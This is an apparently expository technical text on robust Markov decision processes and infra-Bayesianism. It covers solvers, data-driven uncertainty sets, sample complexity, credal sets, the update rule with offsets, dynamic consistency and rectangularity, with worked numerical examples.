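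Linear programming, a standard method for ordinary MDPs, does not work as well for robust ones. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for state-action rectangular polytopes, but it has a separate group of variables for each of the $A^S$ deterministic policies.

### Solving the game without building it

If each uncertainty set is a polytope, we can write the robust MDP as a finite game in which nature picks a corner of the polytope. This becomes difficult when the polytope has many corners. For example, if an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, nature has 184,756 corners to choose from.

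The solver in *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, by Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, avoids listing them by finding nature's best reply directly in each round. For intervals and $L_1$ balls, it does this by sorting. Each round takes polynomial time for polytopes, whether the user describes them by inequalities or by corners, and for balls in any $L_p$ norm where p is a whole number or ∞.

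They concentrate on total rewards without discounting and on long-run averages, where it is harder to know when to stop iterating. The values can change very little in a round of value iteration and still be far from the answer. Their solver therefore computes a lower and an upper bound on the value and stops when the two are close.

Upper bounds can get stuck above the true value. Suppose an agent can move back and forth between two states without reward, or leave and earn 1. If the upper bound for both states starts at 5, each bound stays at 5 because the agent can always move to the other state, whose bound is also 5. The solver prevents this by merging such states and keeping only the actions that leave the merged state.

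For this to work in general, Meggendorfer and colleagues assume that every distribution in a pair's set allows the same next states. Without this assumption, nature may not have a best choice. Suppose a process reaches a goal with probability p, fails with probability $p^2$ and otherwise tries again, and nature picks p. The process eventually reaches the goal with probability $1/(1+p)$ if p is positive, but with probability 0 if p = 0. If nature is trying to maximize this probability, it can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it.

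Meggendorfer and colleagues compared their solver with earlier software on a desktop computer, with a required precision of $10^{-6}$ and a 15-minute time limit. The first three rows below are long-run average problems, compared against a policy-iteration solver that builds the game explicitly. The remaining rows are total-reward problems with interval sets, compared against PRISM, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models.

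| Problem | New solver | Earlier software |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination model, 75 states | under 1 s | 70 s |
| Frozen lake, 10 × 10, multichain | under 1 s | 26 s |
| Frozen lake, 15 × 15, multichain | 2 s | over 15 min |
| Firewire protocol, 46,878 states | 78 s | 111 s |
| Frozen lake, 22,500 states | 52 s | 25 s |
| BRP protocol, 217,155 states | 88 s | 40 s |

The large gaps in the first three rows are partly due to software. The new solver is written in Java and the older one in Python, and the older one needs a list of corners as input. But the older solver also ran out of memory on the contamination model with 100 states, which supports the explanation in terms of corners. PRISM is about as fast as the new solver, but it stops when the values barely change, so it doesn't guarantee precision. In further tests with $L_1$ and $L_2$ balls, the new solver handled models with over a million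 states in under a minute.

### Choosing the size from data

All these algorithms take the size of the set as given. If the planner has a record of past transitions, a common choice is the smallest set that contains the true kernel with high probability. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard version for $L_1$ balls. With $n$ observations of a state-action pair, the radius is

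$$\psi=\sqrt{\frac2n\log\frac{SA\,2^S}{\delta}} ,$$

and with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true distributions at all pairs lie in their balls. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\delta=0.05$ and 1,000 observations per pair, the radius is about 0.4, as in the earlier example. Lowering it to 0.1 takes about 15,700 observations of every pair.

The factor $2^S$ makes the set large. Like the extra $\sqrt S$ in the regret of UOB-REPS, it comes from covering every possible value function at once. Suppose all values lie between 2 and 10. The ball of radius 0.4 lowers the expectation in the example by 1.6. For a single value function, fixed before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same confidence with a reduction of only

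$$8\sqrt{\frac{\log(SA/\delta)}{2n}}\approx0.54 .$$

The planner cannot simply use this smaller margin, because the robust value function depends on the data. Petrik and Russell avoid this problem with a Bayesian argument, which treats the data as fixed and the true kernel as random. The computed value function is then fixed too, so the guarantee needs to hold only for that function.

Their simpler Bayesian method draws many kernels from the posterior distribution and uses the smallest $L_1$ ball around the posterior mean that contains enough of them as a confidence region. Given a value function $V$ and a state-action pair, their main algorithm, RSVF, instead computes from the posterior a number $g$ that the true expected next value exceeds with probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. An uncertainty set gives a safe bound for $V$ if it contains at least one distribution whose expected value is $g$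 or less, even if it does not contain the true distribution. If $g$ were 6.66 in the example, the single distribution (0.433, 0.3, 0.267) would be enough.

The right set depends on the value function and the value function depends on the set, so RSVF alternates between them:

1. Start with one value function and build the smallest $L_1$ balls that are safe for it.
2. Solve the resulting robust MDP.
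3. If the balls are also safe for the new value function, stop. Otherwise add that function to the list, build balls that are safe for the whole list, and solve again.

The procedure may not terminate, in which case the planner can fall back on the credible regions wherever the check still fails.

Petrik and Russell tested the methods on a single transition to five states with values 1 to 5, using 200 simulated datasets and a target confidence of 95%. The bounds from both kinds of confidence region were never too high, so they were looser than necessary. The RSVF bound was too high about 5% of the time, as intended, and was also the tightest. On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, RSVF again gave clearly tighter bounds, but no method's bound was ever too high, so even RSVF was too cautious. The experiments favor the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true models came from the same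 prior those methods used.

RSVF's smaller sets are also less reusable, because a set fitted to one value function may give an unsafe bound for another. A confidence region remains valid if the planner changes the rewards or evaluates another policy.

### How much data a robust learner needs

If the planner also wants protection against changes in the environment after training, it fixes the radius in advance and uses data only to estimate the nominal kernel at the center of the set. Whether this takes more data than ordinary learning depends on the shape of the set and how the planner gets its data.

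Start with a simulator that can sample any state-action pair of the nominal model. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let R be the gap between the highest and lowest worst-case values. With n samples per pair and a total variation ball, the error in each worst-case expectation is of order $R/\sqrt n$, leaving out logarithms. Discounting over many steps can multiply this by $1/(1-\gamma)$, so an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ takes at most about

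$$\frac{SA\,R^2}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples in total. In an ordinary MDP, R can be as large as $1/(1-\gamma)$. In a total variation ball of radius $\sigma$, nature can always give the worst state a probability of at least $\sigma$, so no state can be much better than the worst one. The Bellman equation then implies

$$R\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma+\gamma\sigma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\sigma=0.1$, the largest possible gap falls from 100 to about 9.2, and the upper bound on the number of samples falls by a factor of about 120. The exact factor means little because it compares two upper bounds, but the reduction shows how robustness can make learning easier.

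Kullback-Leibler balls can have the opposite effect, because the worst case can depend heavily on rare events. Suppose a disaster has a nominal probability of one in a million. In a ball of radius 0.08, nature can raise this to about 1%. A learner with 100,000 samples has a 90% chance of never having seen the disaster, in which case it would estimate the probability as zero and nature could not raise it at all. In ordinary planning, this mistake changes the expected loss by a millionth of the loss from the disaster, but in robust planning it changes the worst-case expected loss by about a hundredth of it. A total variation ball avoids the problem, because nature can add the same probability to the disaster whether or not the learner has seen it.

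An ordinary learner working from logged data needs the log to cover the states that a good policy visits under the nominal kernel. A robust learner also needs it to cover the states that nature could send the learner to, which the log may not include. If a state-action pair has no observations, its confidence region has to include every distribution over next states, so the guarantee there is as low as it can be.

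If the learner can only interact with the nominal model, even unlimited data may not be enough to find a robust policy. Suppose state x is unreachable under the nominal kernel, but a total variation ball lets nature send the learner there with probability 0.1. One of two actions at x earns 10 and the other earns nothing. The learner cannot find out which during training, so if each is equally likely to be the good one, it loses 0.5 on average compared with a planner who knows. A simulator that can start in x solves the problem. Using a Kullback-Leibler or chi-squared ball also avoids it, because nature then cannot send the learner to x. Even so, states that are rare under the nominal kernel still take many episodes to visit.

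### Training at the center of a ball

Appel and Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, object that work on robust MDPs assumes each uncertainty set is a ball in some metric and the learner trains at its center. The simulator and interaction settings above fit this description exactly. In both, the learner trains in the nominal model, and nature acts only after training.

The uncertainty set need not be a ball, because the robust Bellman equation works for any compact state-action rectangular set. Meggendorfer and colleagues' solver accepts sets defined by arbitrary linear constraints, which need not have a natural center. Balls are popular because they are easy to describe and make nature's problem easy to solve.

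The part about centers is only partly right for sets built from data, because there the learner trains in the true environment, which may be anywhere in the set, and the center is an estimate. But the usual confidence regions assume that one fixed kernel produced all the data. Suppose an action succeeds 90% of the time in half of the training episodes and 10% of the time in the other half. After 10,000 trials the observed success rate is about 50%, and a 95% Hoeffding interval runs from about 0.486 to 0.514, which excludes both 0.9 and 0.1.

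A planner who knows the range in advance can compute a valid policy from the interval 0.1 to 0.9 without training. If the planner does not know the range, more data of this kind only narrow the interval around the wrong value. Learning while nature acts adversarially therefore needs different algorithms.

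## Credal sets over environments in infra-Bayesianism

Robust planning assumes that we can write down a set of transition kernels over a manageable number of states. Kosoy and Appel started from the harder case in which realizability fails, meaning that none of the learner's hypotheses exactly describes the true environment. This happens when the world contains the learner, because the learner can only compute with hypotheses simpler than itself. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* describes the realizable case as usually just a toy model.

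Bayesian theory offers few guarantees in this situation. The known results require strong assumptions, such as ergodicity, which roughly means that the environment settles into a stable long-run distribution. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objected that physical systems reach such a state only at thermodynamic equilibrium, and that everything interesting happens before then.

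A learner that cannot describe its whole environment may still be able to learn some of the environment's properties. Kosoy's example is an infinite sequence of bits in which every other bit is zero and the rest may follow no computable rule. The matching hypothesis is the set of all distributions in which every other bit is zero with probability 1, so it makes no prediction about the rest.

A Bayesian could take a weighted average of this set, but the result is a single distribution that assigns probabilities to the free bits. If it gives each free bit an even chance, the learner will accept any bet on a free bit at better than even odds. A process that can compute the learner's bets can then make it lose every time. A learner that keeps the whole set, without weights, declines these bets because they don't guarantee a gain. Kosoy describes the Bayesian's mistake as a dogmatic belief that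 the world is computationally simple, which follows from having only simple hypotheses.

### From credal sets to causal laws

With two possible outcomes, a credal set is just an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45. In general it is a closed convex set C of distributions, and the worst-case expectation of a reward function f is

$$\underline{\mathbb E}_C[f]=\min_{p\in C}\mathbb E_p[f].$$

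Requiring convexity does not change this minimum, because an average of several expectations is never lower than the lowest of them. This is consistent with the coin game, where allowing every coin between the two biased ones lowered the player's guarantee. The credal sets here contain distributions over whole histories, so mixing the two coins means drawing one of them at the start and using it throughout, rather than tossing a fair coin.

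An environment e gives the probability $e(o\mid h,a)$ of each observation o after history h and action a. It needs no states, and its response may depend on everything that has happened so far. Together, a policy $\pi$ and an environment e determine a distribution $e^\pi$ over histories. A crisp causal law assigns to each policy the credal set that a set of environments $\mathcal E$ produces:

$$\Lambda(\pi)=\overline{\mathrm{conv}}\,\{e^\pi:e\in\mathcal E\},$$

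where the right-hand side is the smallest closed convex set that contains all the $e^\pi$. An agent that is certain of one law chooses the policy with the best worst case,

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\Lambda(\pi)}\ \mathbb E_p[f],$$

where f is the total reward of a history, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. This maximum is the worst-case value $v^*$ for the set $\mathcal E$.

The hypothesis is the law rather than the set of environments, because different sets can be indistinguishable. Suppose there are two actions and two outcomes, and the set contains one environment that always gives outcome 0 and another that always gives outcome 1. Adding an environment in which the outcome equals the action doesn't change the law, because under any deterministic policy this environment produces a history that the set already allowed.

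Infra-Bayesianism uses deterministic policies. An agent that randomizes assumes it has random bits that nothing else can read or influence. An infra-Bayesian agent instead uses a random number generator that belongs to the environment, and its credal set can include environments where the generator is biased or insecure. In matching pennies, whether flipping a coin protects the agent depends on which generators the set allows.

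Laws can also have more structure. A supra-MDP has states, like an ordinary MDP, but its transition kernel returns a credal set instead of a single probability distribution. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* covers the known regret bounds for such models.

### Weighted mixtures and unweighted sets

An agent that is unsure which of several laws holds can combine them in two ways. If it gives law $\Lambda_i$ the weight $w_i$, the value of a policy is

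$$\sum_i w_i\min_{p\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}\mathbb E_p[f].$$

Aryal and colleagues call this a classical mixture. Nature may choose any distribution within each law but cannot change the weights. A Knightian mixture has no weights, and nature also chooses the law, so the value is the lowest of the individual laws' minimums.

Suppose the driver from the opening example has two laws for the highway. The probability of a jam is between 0.1 and 0.2 under the optimistic law and between 0.4 and 0.6 under the pessimistic one. The highway earns 1.9 minus this probability, so it guarantees 1.7 and 1.3, respectively. With weight w on the pessimistic law, the classical mixture gives 1.7 − 0.4w. The side road earns 1.6, so the driver takes the highway if w is below 0.25 and the side road otherwise. In a Knightian mixture, the highway guarantees only 1.3, so the driver takes the side road.

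Weights on laws are harder to interpret than weights on ordinary hypotheses, because several laws can be true of the same world, such as "every other bit is zero" and "every fourth bit is zero". One interpretation is that a law's weight expresses how much it matters to the agent to do well under that law. Complex laws take longer to learn, so they get less weight.

### One unknown in two branches

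In the next example, the agent enters branch 1 or branch 2 with equal probability and sees which one it is in. In either branch it can take a risky act, which earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, or a safe act, which always earns 0.4. The risky act succeeds with probability $\theta$ in branch 1 and $1-\theta$ in branch 2. The agent knows only that $\theta$ lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The numbers are illustrative.

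If the agent takes the risk in both branches, its expected reward is

$$0.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)=0.5$$

for every $\theta$. Nature cannot make the risky act worse in one branch without making it better in the other. No policy can guarantee more, because at $\theta=0.5$ neither act earns more than 0.5 in either branch.

The coupling between the branches is essential. The smallest rectangular set containing this one removes the coupling, so nature can choose the two success probabilities independently, each between 0.2 and 0.8. The table compares the guaranteed rewards.

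| Policy | One $\theta$ for both branches | Independent probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Risk in both branches | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Risk in one, play safe in the other | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Play safe in both branches | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With independent probabilities the best policy is to play safe, and the guarantee falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

Suppose the agent keeps the coupled set, plans to take the risk in both branches, and finds itself in branch 1. It updates in the obvious way, using Bayes' rule to condition every distribution in the set on this observation. The branch gives no information about $\theta$, so the risky act succeeds with some probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The risky act guarantees only 0.2, while the safe act guarantees 0.4, so the agent abandons its plan and plays safe.

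The same thing happens in branch 2. An agent that updates this way always plays safe and earns 0.4, although its original plan would have earned 0.5 on average. Before the branch was known, the agent would have accepted a loss of up to 0.1 to commit to the plan. The agent is dynamically inconsistent, meaning its later choices can conflict with its own best plan. The plan was a hedge, since any $\theta$ that is bad in branch 1 is good in branch 2. In branch 1, separate updating discards what would have happened in branch 2, so the agent no longer takes the hedge into account.

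### Rectangular sets of priors

Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, worked out which sets of distributions avoid this conflict. They consider a decision maker who receives information in known stages and always maximizes the worst-case expected utility over a set of priors. Under their axiom of dynamic consistency, if two plans agree up to the present and one will be at least as good as the other whatever the decision maker learns at the next stage, it must be at least as good now. The agent in the example violates this axiom because it prefers the safe act in each branch, but beforehand it prefers to take the risk in both.

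With two branches, a set $\mathcal C$ is rectangular if, for any three members m, p and q,

$$m(1)\,p(\cdot\mid 1)+m(2)\,q(\cdot\mid 2)$$

is also a member. In other words, the set must allow any combination of branch probabilities from one member, behavior in branch 1 from another and behavior in branch 2 from a third. The coupled set fails this test. Taking branch 1 from the member with $\theta=0.2$ and branch 2 from the member with $\theta=0.8$ gives a success probability of 0.2 in both, which no single $\theta$ allows.

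Epstein and Schneider prove that such a decision maker is dynamically consistent if and only if the set is rectangular and each prior is updated separately by Bayes' rule. One can build a rectangular set by choosing any sets of probabilities for each next step and combining them backwards from the last stage. One can enlarge any other set to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. In the example, enlarging the set makes the agent consistent, because it plans to play safe and then does so, but lowers its guarantee from 0.5 to 0.4.

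The enlargement can also discard facts the agent knows. Suppose an Ellsberg urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the agent first learns whether it is green. The probability of green lies between 0 and 2/3. If the ball is not green, the probability that it is red ranges from 1/3, when there are no green balls, to 1, when there are no blue ones. More green balls mean fewer blue ones, so these two probabilities rise together, and the enlargement discards this link.

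The smallest rectangular set lets the probability of the first observation and the conditional probabilities after it vary independently. The probability of red then ranges from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that it is 1/3. A bet on "blue or green" wins with probability 2/3, but its guaranteed probability of winning falls to zero. If the agent instead first learned whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Rectangularity therefore depends on the order in which information arrives as well as on what the agent believes.

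Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that dynamic consistency may be limiting, but they defend it because a theory without it must explain how a decision maker resolves the conflict between earlier and later preferences. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that similar restrictions apply beyond worst-case preferences. In the consumption problems they study, recursive preferences imply constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome does not change the decision maker's attitude to ambiguity. They derive this from an equation that generalizes rectangularity.

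Epstein and Schneider's result also relies on the axiom that preferences depend only on events that are still possible. Infra-Bayesianism drops this axiom, so the agent can keep the coupled set and its plan.

### Keeping the value of the other branch

Updating each distribution in a credal set separately by Bayes' rule discards the probability that the distribution gave to the observation and the expected reward that the agent's plan earns in the branches that did not happen. The infra-Bayesian update keeps the first by not rescaling the distribution's remaining probability to 1, and the second by adding it as an offset.

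In the example, every $\theta$ gives branch 1 a probability of 0.5. The plan takes the risk in branch 2, so the offset is $0.5(1-\theta)$. In branch 1, the two acts therefore score

$$\text{risky: }\ 0.5\,\theta+0.5(1-\theta)=0.5,\qquad \text{safe: }\ 0.5\times0.4+0.5(1-\theta).$$

The worst case for the safe act is $\theta=0.8$, where it scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. The risky act scores 0.5, so the agent keeps to its plan.

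The table compares the two ways of updating at the ends of the interval, where the worst case always lies.

| Act in branch 1 | $\theta=0.2$ | $\theta=0.8$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, separate updating | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Safe, separate updating | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Risky, with offset | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safe, with offset | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same reasoning works in general. With the offset, an act's score in the current branch is the worst-case value of the whole policy that takes that act here and follows the plan everywhere else. If no policy has a higher worst-case value than the plan, then no act scores higher than the planned one, so the agent has no reason to depart from the plan.

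Keeping the probabilities unscaled matters when the distributions disagree about how likely the observation was. If one distribution gave it a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.1, losing a reward of 0.5 after the observation lowers the original expected value by 0.45 under the first and 0.05 under the second. Rescaling both probabilities to 1 would make both losses 0.5.

### Infradistributions

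Repeated updates of this kind need a more general object than a credal set. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale and $b\ge0$ is an offset. Its score for a reward function f is $\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b$. An infradistribution is a closed convex set of such pairs, and its value for f is the lowest score:

$$\underline{\mathbb E}[f]=\min_{(\lambda\mu,b)}\big\{\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b\big\},\qquad \underline{\mathbb E}[0]=0,\quad \underline{\mathbb E}[1]=1.$$

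The two conditions on the right ensure that a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1. The full definition also adds every element that never lowers the minimum, including some signed measures, so that two sets that give every reward function the same value become the same infradistribution. A credal set is the special case where every element, apart from these added ones, has scale 1 and offset 0. Kosoy and Appel call it a crisp infradistribution.

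One can also define an infradistribution without measures, as a rule that assigns a value to every reward function. An ordinary distribution gives a linear rule, because expectations add up. An infradistribution gives a rule that is monotone, meaning that higher rewards never lower the value, and concave, meaning that the value of an average of two reward functions is at least the average of their values. In branch 1, before any offset, a bet on success and a bet on failure each guarantee 0.2, but half of each bet pays 0.5 for certain. The rule is concave because hedging can raise the guaranteed value in this way. The rules that are monotone, concave and continuous and that satisfy the two scaling conditions are exactly the infradistributions.

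In the general update, the agent observes an event B and has a plan that earns a reward g outside B. Each a-measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\ \longmapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu\,\mathbf 1_B,\;\; b+\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[\mathbf 1_{\text{not }B}\;g]\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1_B$ keeps only the probability inside B. Let $k_0$ be the lowest score when every history in B earns 0, and $k_1$ the lowest score when every history in B earns 1. To restore the scale, the agent subtracts $k_0$ from every offset and divides everything by $k_1-k_0$. In the example, $k_0=0.1$ and $k_1=0.6$, so the risky act's score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and the safe act's from 0.3 to 0.4, which leaves their order unchanged. If there is only one distribution, subtracting $k_0$ removes the whole offset, and the result is Bayes' rule.

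The agent only needs to store the corners of the set. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners. In the example, the agent can keep just the a-measures for $\theta=0.2$ and $\theta=0.8$, which have scale 1 and offsets of 0.6 and 0 after rescaling.

If the agent has a weighted mixture of laws, it updates each law separately and multiplies its weight by that law's $k_1-k_0$. Suppose two laws, each with weight 0.5, describe an act that can succeed or fail. One law allows success probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8, and the other allows only 0.6 to 0.8. The agent sees a success. If a failure would have earned nothing, the factors are the lowest probabilities of success, 0.2 and 0.6, and the weight of the narrower law rises to 0.75 after normalization. If a failure would have earned the full reward of 1, the factors are the highest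 probabilities of success, both 0.8, so the weights stay the same.

The factor therefore reflects both how likely the observation was and how much the agent's reward depends on what happens afterward. If the reward under a law does not depend on what happens afterward, that law has a factor of zero and is eliminated.

Economists had already studied this kind of update. Wang (2003) describes a family of rules by Gilboa and Schmeidler that assign a payoff to the event that did not happen. For one class of preferences, Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the updated preferences stay in the class only if this payoff is the highest or lowest possible. The show notes for a later AXRP episode, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, credit their paper *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* with the infra-Bayesian update rule. In the two-branch example, a constant payoff would still lead the agent to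 abandon its plan and play safe, because it gives every $\theta$ the same offset. The offset has to vary with $\theta$, as the reward from the agent's actual plan does.

### Pessimism and the choice of set

Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism is "sort of pessimistic", because the agent imagines it is playing a zero-sum game. If branch 1 were the whole problem, the agent would play safe even if the true $\theta$ were 0.8, and would lose 0.4 on average each time.

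Learning can reduce this loss. An agent whose prior also includes the narrower law, with $\theta$ between 0.6 and 0.8, can learn to rely on it and then guarantee at least 0.6. The agent remains pessimistic wherever no law in its prior captures the regularity. The two-branch example also shows that a worst-case agent need not avoid risk. The agent takes the risky act in both branches because it knows how their success probabilities are linked.

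The agent could instead minimize its worst-case regret, which would make it less sensitive to environments where every policy does badly. A commenter on *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* rejects this alternative because it does not work well with learning. The closest existing theory covers adversarial bandits, but minimizing the same kind of regret is statistically intractable in MDPs, as the combination lock example shows.

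Choosing the set is a more serious difficulty. Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but does not remove it, because the guarantee holds only if the true environment belongs to one of the agent's laws. The coupled set has the higher guarantee because it rests on a stronger assumption. If the risky act succeeds with probability 0.2 in both branches, the agent that trusts the coupling earns 0.2, which is less than it would have earned by playing safe.

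Small errors do less harm. If the success probability in branch 2 may fall short of $1-\theta$ by up to $\varepsilon$, taking the risk in both branches still guarantees $0.5-\varepsilon/2$, which is better than playing safe as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.2. But the agent cannot work out from the mathematics how large $\varepsilon$ might be. Any claim about how two branches are linked must be based on knowledge of the problem or repeated experience of both branches.

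### Caring about a branch that did not happen

With offsets, the right act in one branch depends on what the agent would have done in the other. If the agent had planned to play safe in branch 2, the offset is 0.2 for every $\theta$. In branch 1 the risky act then scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.3 and the safe act scores 0.4, so the agent should now play safe. Two agents with the same set and observations can therefore choose different acts.

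This also means that an agent that plans to "risk in both branches" keeps its plan after the update, and so does one that plans to "play safe in both branches", although the safe plan guarantees 0.1 less. The update stops an agent from abandoning a good plan, but it does not move an agent from a worse plan to a better one. To find the best plan, the agent has to compare whole policies.

A critic can object that branch 2 is now irrelevant, because nothing the agent does in branch 1 can change what would have happened there. The risky act may also have only a 20% chance of success when the agent could take a certain 0.4. Kosoy replies that ignoring the other branch leads to worse policies, and her main example is counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for \$100. On tails, it pays the agent \$10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would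 have paid on heads. An agent that pays gains \$4,950 on average, while one that refuses gains nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent that considers only its current branch will refuse.

*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models the predictor with a further generalization of credal sets, in which the probabilities may sum to less than 1. Nature may choose any prediction, but any course of events in which the agent acts against it loses its probability. Nature maximizes expected loss, and the missing probability adds nothing to that loss. On a scale where winning \$10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying \$100 is a loss of 1, getting nothing is a loss of about 0.99. Nature's best choice is to predict correctly whether the agent pays or refuses, so the worst-case expected loss is 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, and the agent pays. Kosoy notes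 that this method can fail if the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has probability zero.

Whether this answers the critic depends on what the agent is trying to guarantee. The guaranteed 0.5 in the two-branch example is an average over both branches, so it doesn't guarantee any particular reward in branch 1. An agent that will face the choice many times, in both branches, earns more by keeping to its plan, but one that faces it once and cares only about its reward from now on has a good reason to play safe.

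## When a credal set is a rectangular uncertainty set

A rectangular set cannot express the link in the two-branch example without lowering the agent's guarantee. Many other credal sets have no such links, and for those sets infra-Bayesian planning and robust planning are the same problem.

### Supra-MDPs

A supra-MDP has the states, actions, losses and discount factor of an ordinary MDP, but its transition kernel returns a credal set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ instead of one distribution. The agent sees the state $s$, takes an action $a$ and incurs the loss $\ell(s,a)$. Some distribution in $\mathcal P(s,a)$ then produces the next state. "Supra" refers to the highest expected loss, which the agent minimizes, and "infra" refers to the lowest expected reward. We use losses until we reach Newcomb's problem.

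Each state-action pair has its own credal set, so the allowed kernels form the product $\prod_{s,a}\mathcal P(s,a)$. A supra-MDP is therefore a robust MDP with a state-action rectangular uncertainty set whose factors are closed and convex. Appel and Kosoy (2025) call it a robust MDP in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

Since requiring closed convex sets doesn't change the worst case, every state-action rectangular robust MDP has the same value as some supra-MDP.

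The minimax recursion is also the same. With n steps left and $V_0=0$,

$$V_n(s)=\min_a\Big\{\ell(s,a)+\gamma\max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_{n-1}(s')\Big\}.$$

This is robust value iteration.

A supra-MDP seems unable to express links between the actions at one state. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2023) shows why such links matter, using the example of a store where demand does not depend on how much the manager orders. Under a state-action rectangular set, nature can still make demand low after a large order and high after a small one.

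Infra-Bayesian agents can use these links by treating randomization as an action. In the coin game, where heads has probability $\theta$, either 0.1 or 0.9, betting on either side wins with probability between 0.1 and 0.9. A third action, betting at random, wins with probability $0.5\,\theta+0.5\,(1-\theta)=0.5$ whichever coin nature uses, so its credal set contains a single distribution. The game with three actions is a supra-MDP and guarantees 0.5, the same as the state-rectangular game. If nature can predict the random number generator, the third action's credal set also widens to the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and the guarantee falls to 0.1. In general the agent needs a separate action for every mixture of the original actions, which makes the action set infinite.

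### Copolicies

A copolicy is nature's counterpart to the agent's policy. For every history h and action a, it picks a distribution

$$\sigma(h,a)\in\mathcal P(s_h,a),$$

where $s_h$ is the current state. The allowed set depends only on the current state and action, but nature's choice from it may depend on everything that has happened. In the tiger example, the extinction risk in a year without management could be 0.2 if the group also did nothing the year before, and 0.08 otherwise. An ordinary MDP has exactly one copolicy, because each of its sets contains one distribution.

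If the agent observes the state, a copolicy gives the probability of each next observation after any history and action, which is the definition of an environment. All the copolicies together form a set of environments, and this set generates the crisp causal law

$$\Lambda(\pi)=\{\sigma^\pi:\sigma\text{ is a copolicy}\},$$

where $\sigma^\pi$ is the distribution over histories that results when $\pi$ meets $\sigma$.

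Taking the convex hull adds nothing, because a mixture of copolicies has the same effect as a single copolicy. Suppose nature draws one of the two biased coins at random and uses it for every toss. Heads then has probability 0.5 on the first toss, 0.82 after one head and 0.18 after one tail. All these probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so a copolicy that depends on the history can produce them without a hidden choice of coin.

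A copolicy may also react to the current state, which can change the credal set. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) describes a robot that starts at the first of three points and tries to move one point forward at each of two steps. Each move succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The program picks one probability for each move, regardless of the robot's position. The credal set over final positions is a triangle, and the highest probability of ending at the middle point is 0.48.

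In a supra-MDP with the same intervals, nature may choose the second probability after seeing where the robot is. It can use 0.6 for the first move, then 0.9 if the robot is still at the start and 0.6 if it has already moved. The robot then ends at the middle point with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.60. The program's triangle excludes this possibility because it links the two positions.

Wang, Si and colleagues study 36 cases, which differ in what the planner and nature may remember, how the uncertainty set links nature's choices and whether the planner may randomize. The robust Bellman equation can fail in five of them, all of which let the planner's policy depend on more information than nature's choices do. None of the five has a state-action rectangular set, so nature's memory does not affect the worst-case value of a supra-MDP. Wang and colleagues point out that allowing for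 memory is still useful, because variables the agent cannot observe can make a real system appear to depend on its history.

The sets $\Lambda(\pi)$ are also rectangular in Epstein and Schneider's sense, since nature can choose separately after every history. An agent that is certain of one supra-MDP can therefore update each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule without becoming dynamically inconsistent. It doesn't need offsets, and it only has to remember the current state.

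### Why a stationary policy is enough

The earlier proof that a stationary policy is optimal used the robust Bellman equation. An infra-Bayesian proof reaches the same result by repeatedly improving a policy. Let $W(\pi)$ be the worst-case discounted loss of policy $\pi$, and let $W(\pi\mid h_n)$ be its worst-case loss from step n onward after history $h_n$. Then

$$W(\pi)=\max_{\sigma}\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\,\ell(s_k,a_k)+\gamma^n\,W(\pi\mid h_n)\Big],$$

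where the maximum is over nature's choices in the first n steps. The formula holds because nature can choose the worst continuation after each history separately.

Suppose the agent follows $\pi$ for n steps and then switches to a policy that is optimal from the state it has reached. Switching cannot increase the last term for any history, so it cannot increase the worst-case loss.

For each state $s$, let $d(s)$ be the first action of a fixed optimal policy from $s$. An optimal policy exists because the set of deterministic policies is compact and the worst-case loss is continuous in the policy. Consider a policy that begins as the optimal policy from $s_0$, switches after the first step to the optimal policy from the new state, switches again after the second step, and so on. No switch increases the worst-case loss. With $k$ switches, the policy follows $d$ for at least the first $k$ steps,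 so if losses lie between 0 and 1, its worst-case loss differs from that of always following $d$ by at most $\gamma^k/(1-\gamma)$. This bound goes to zero as $k$ grows, so the stationary policy $d$ is optimal.

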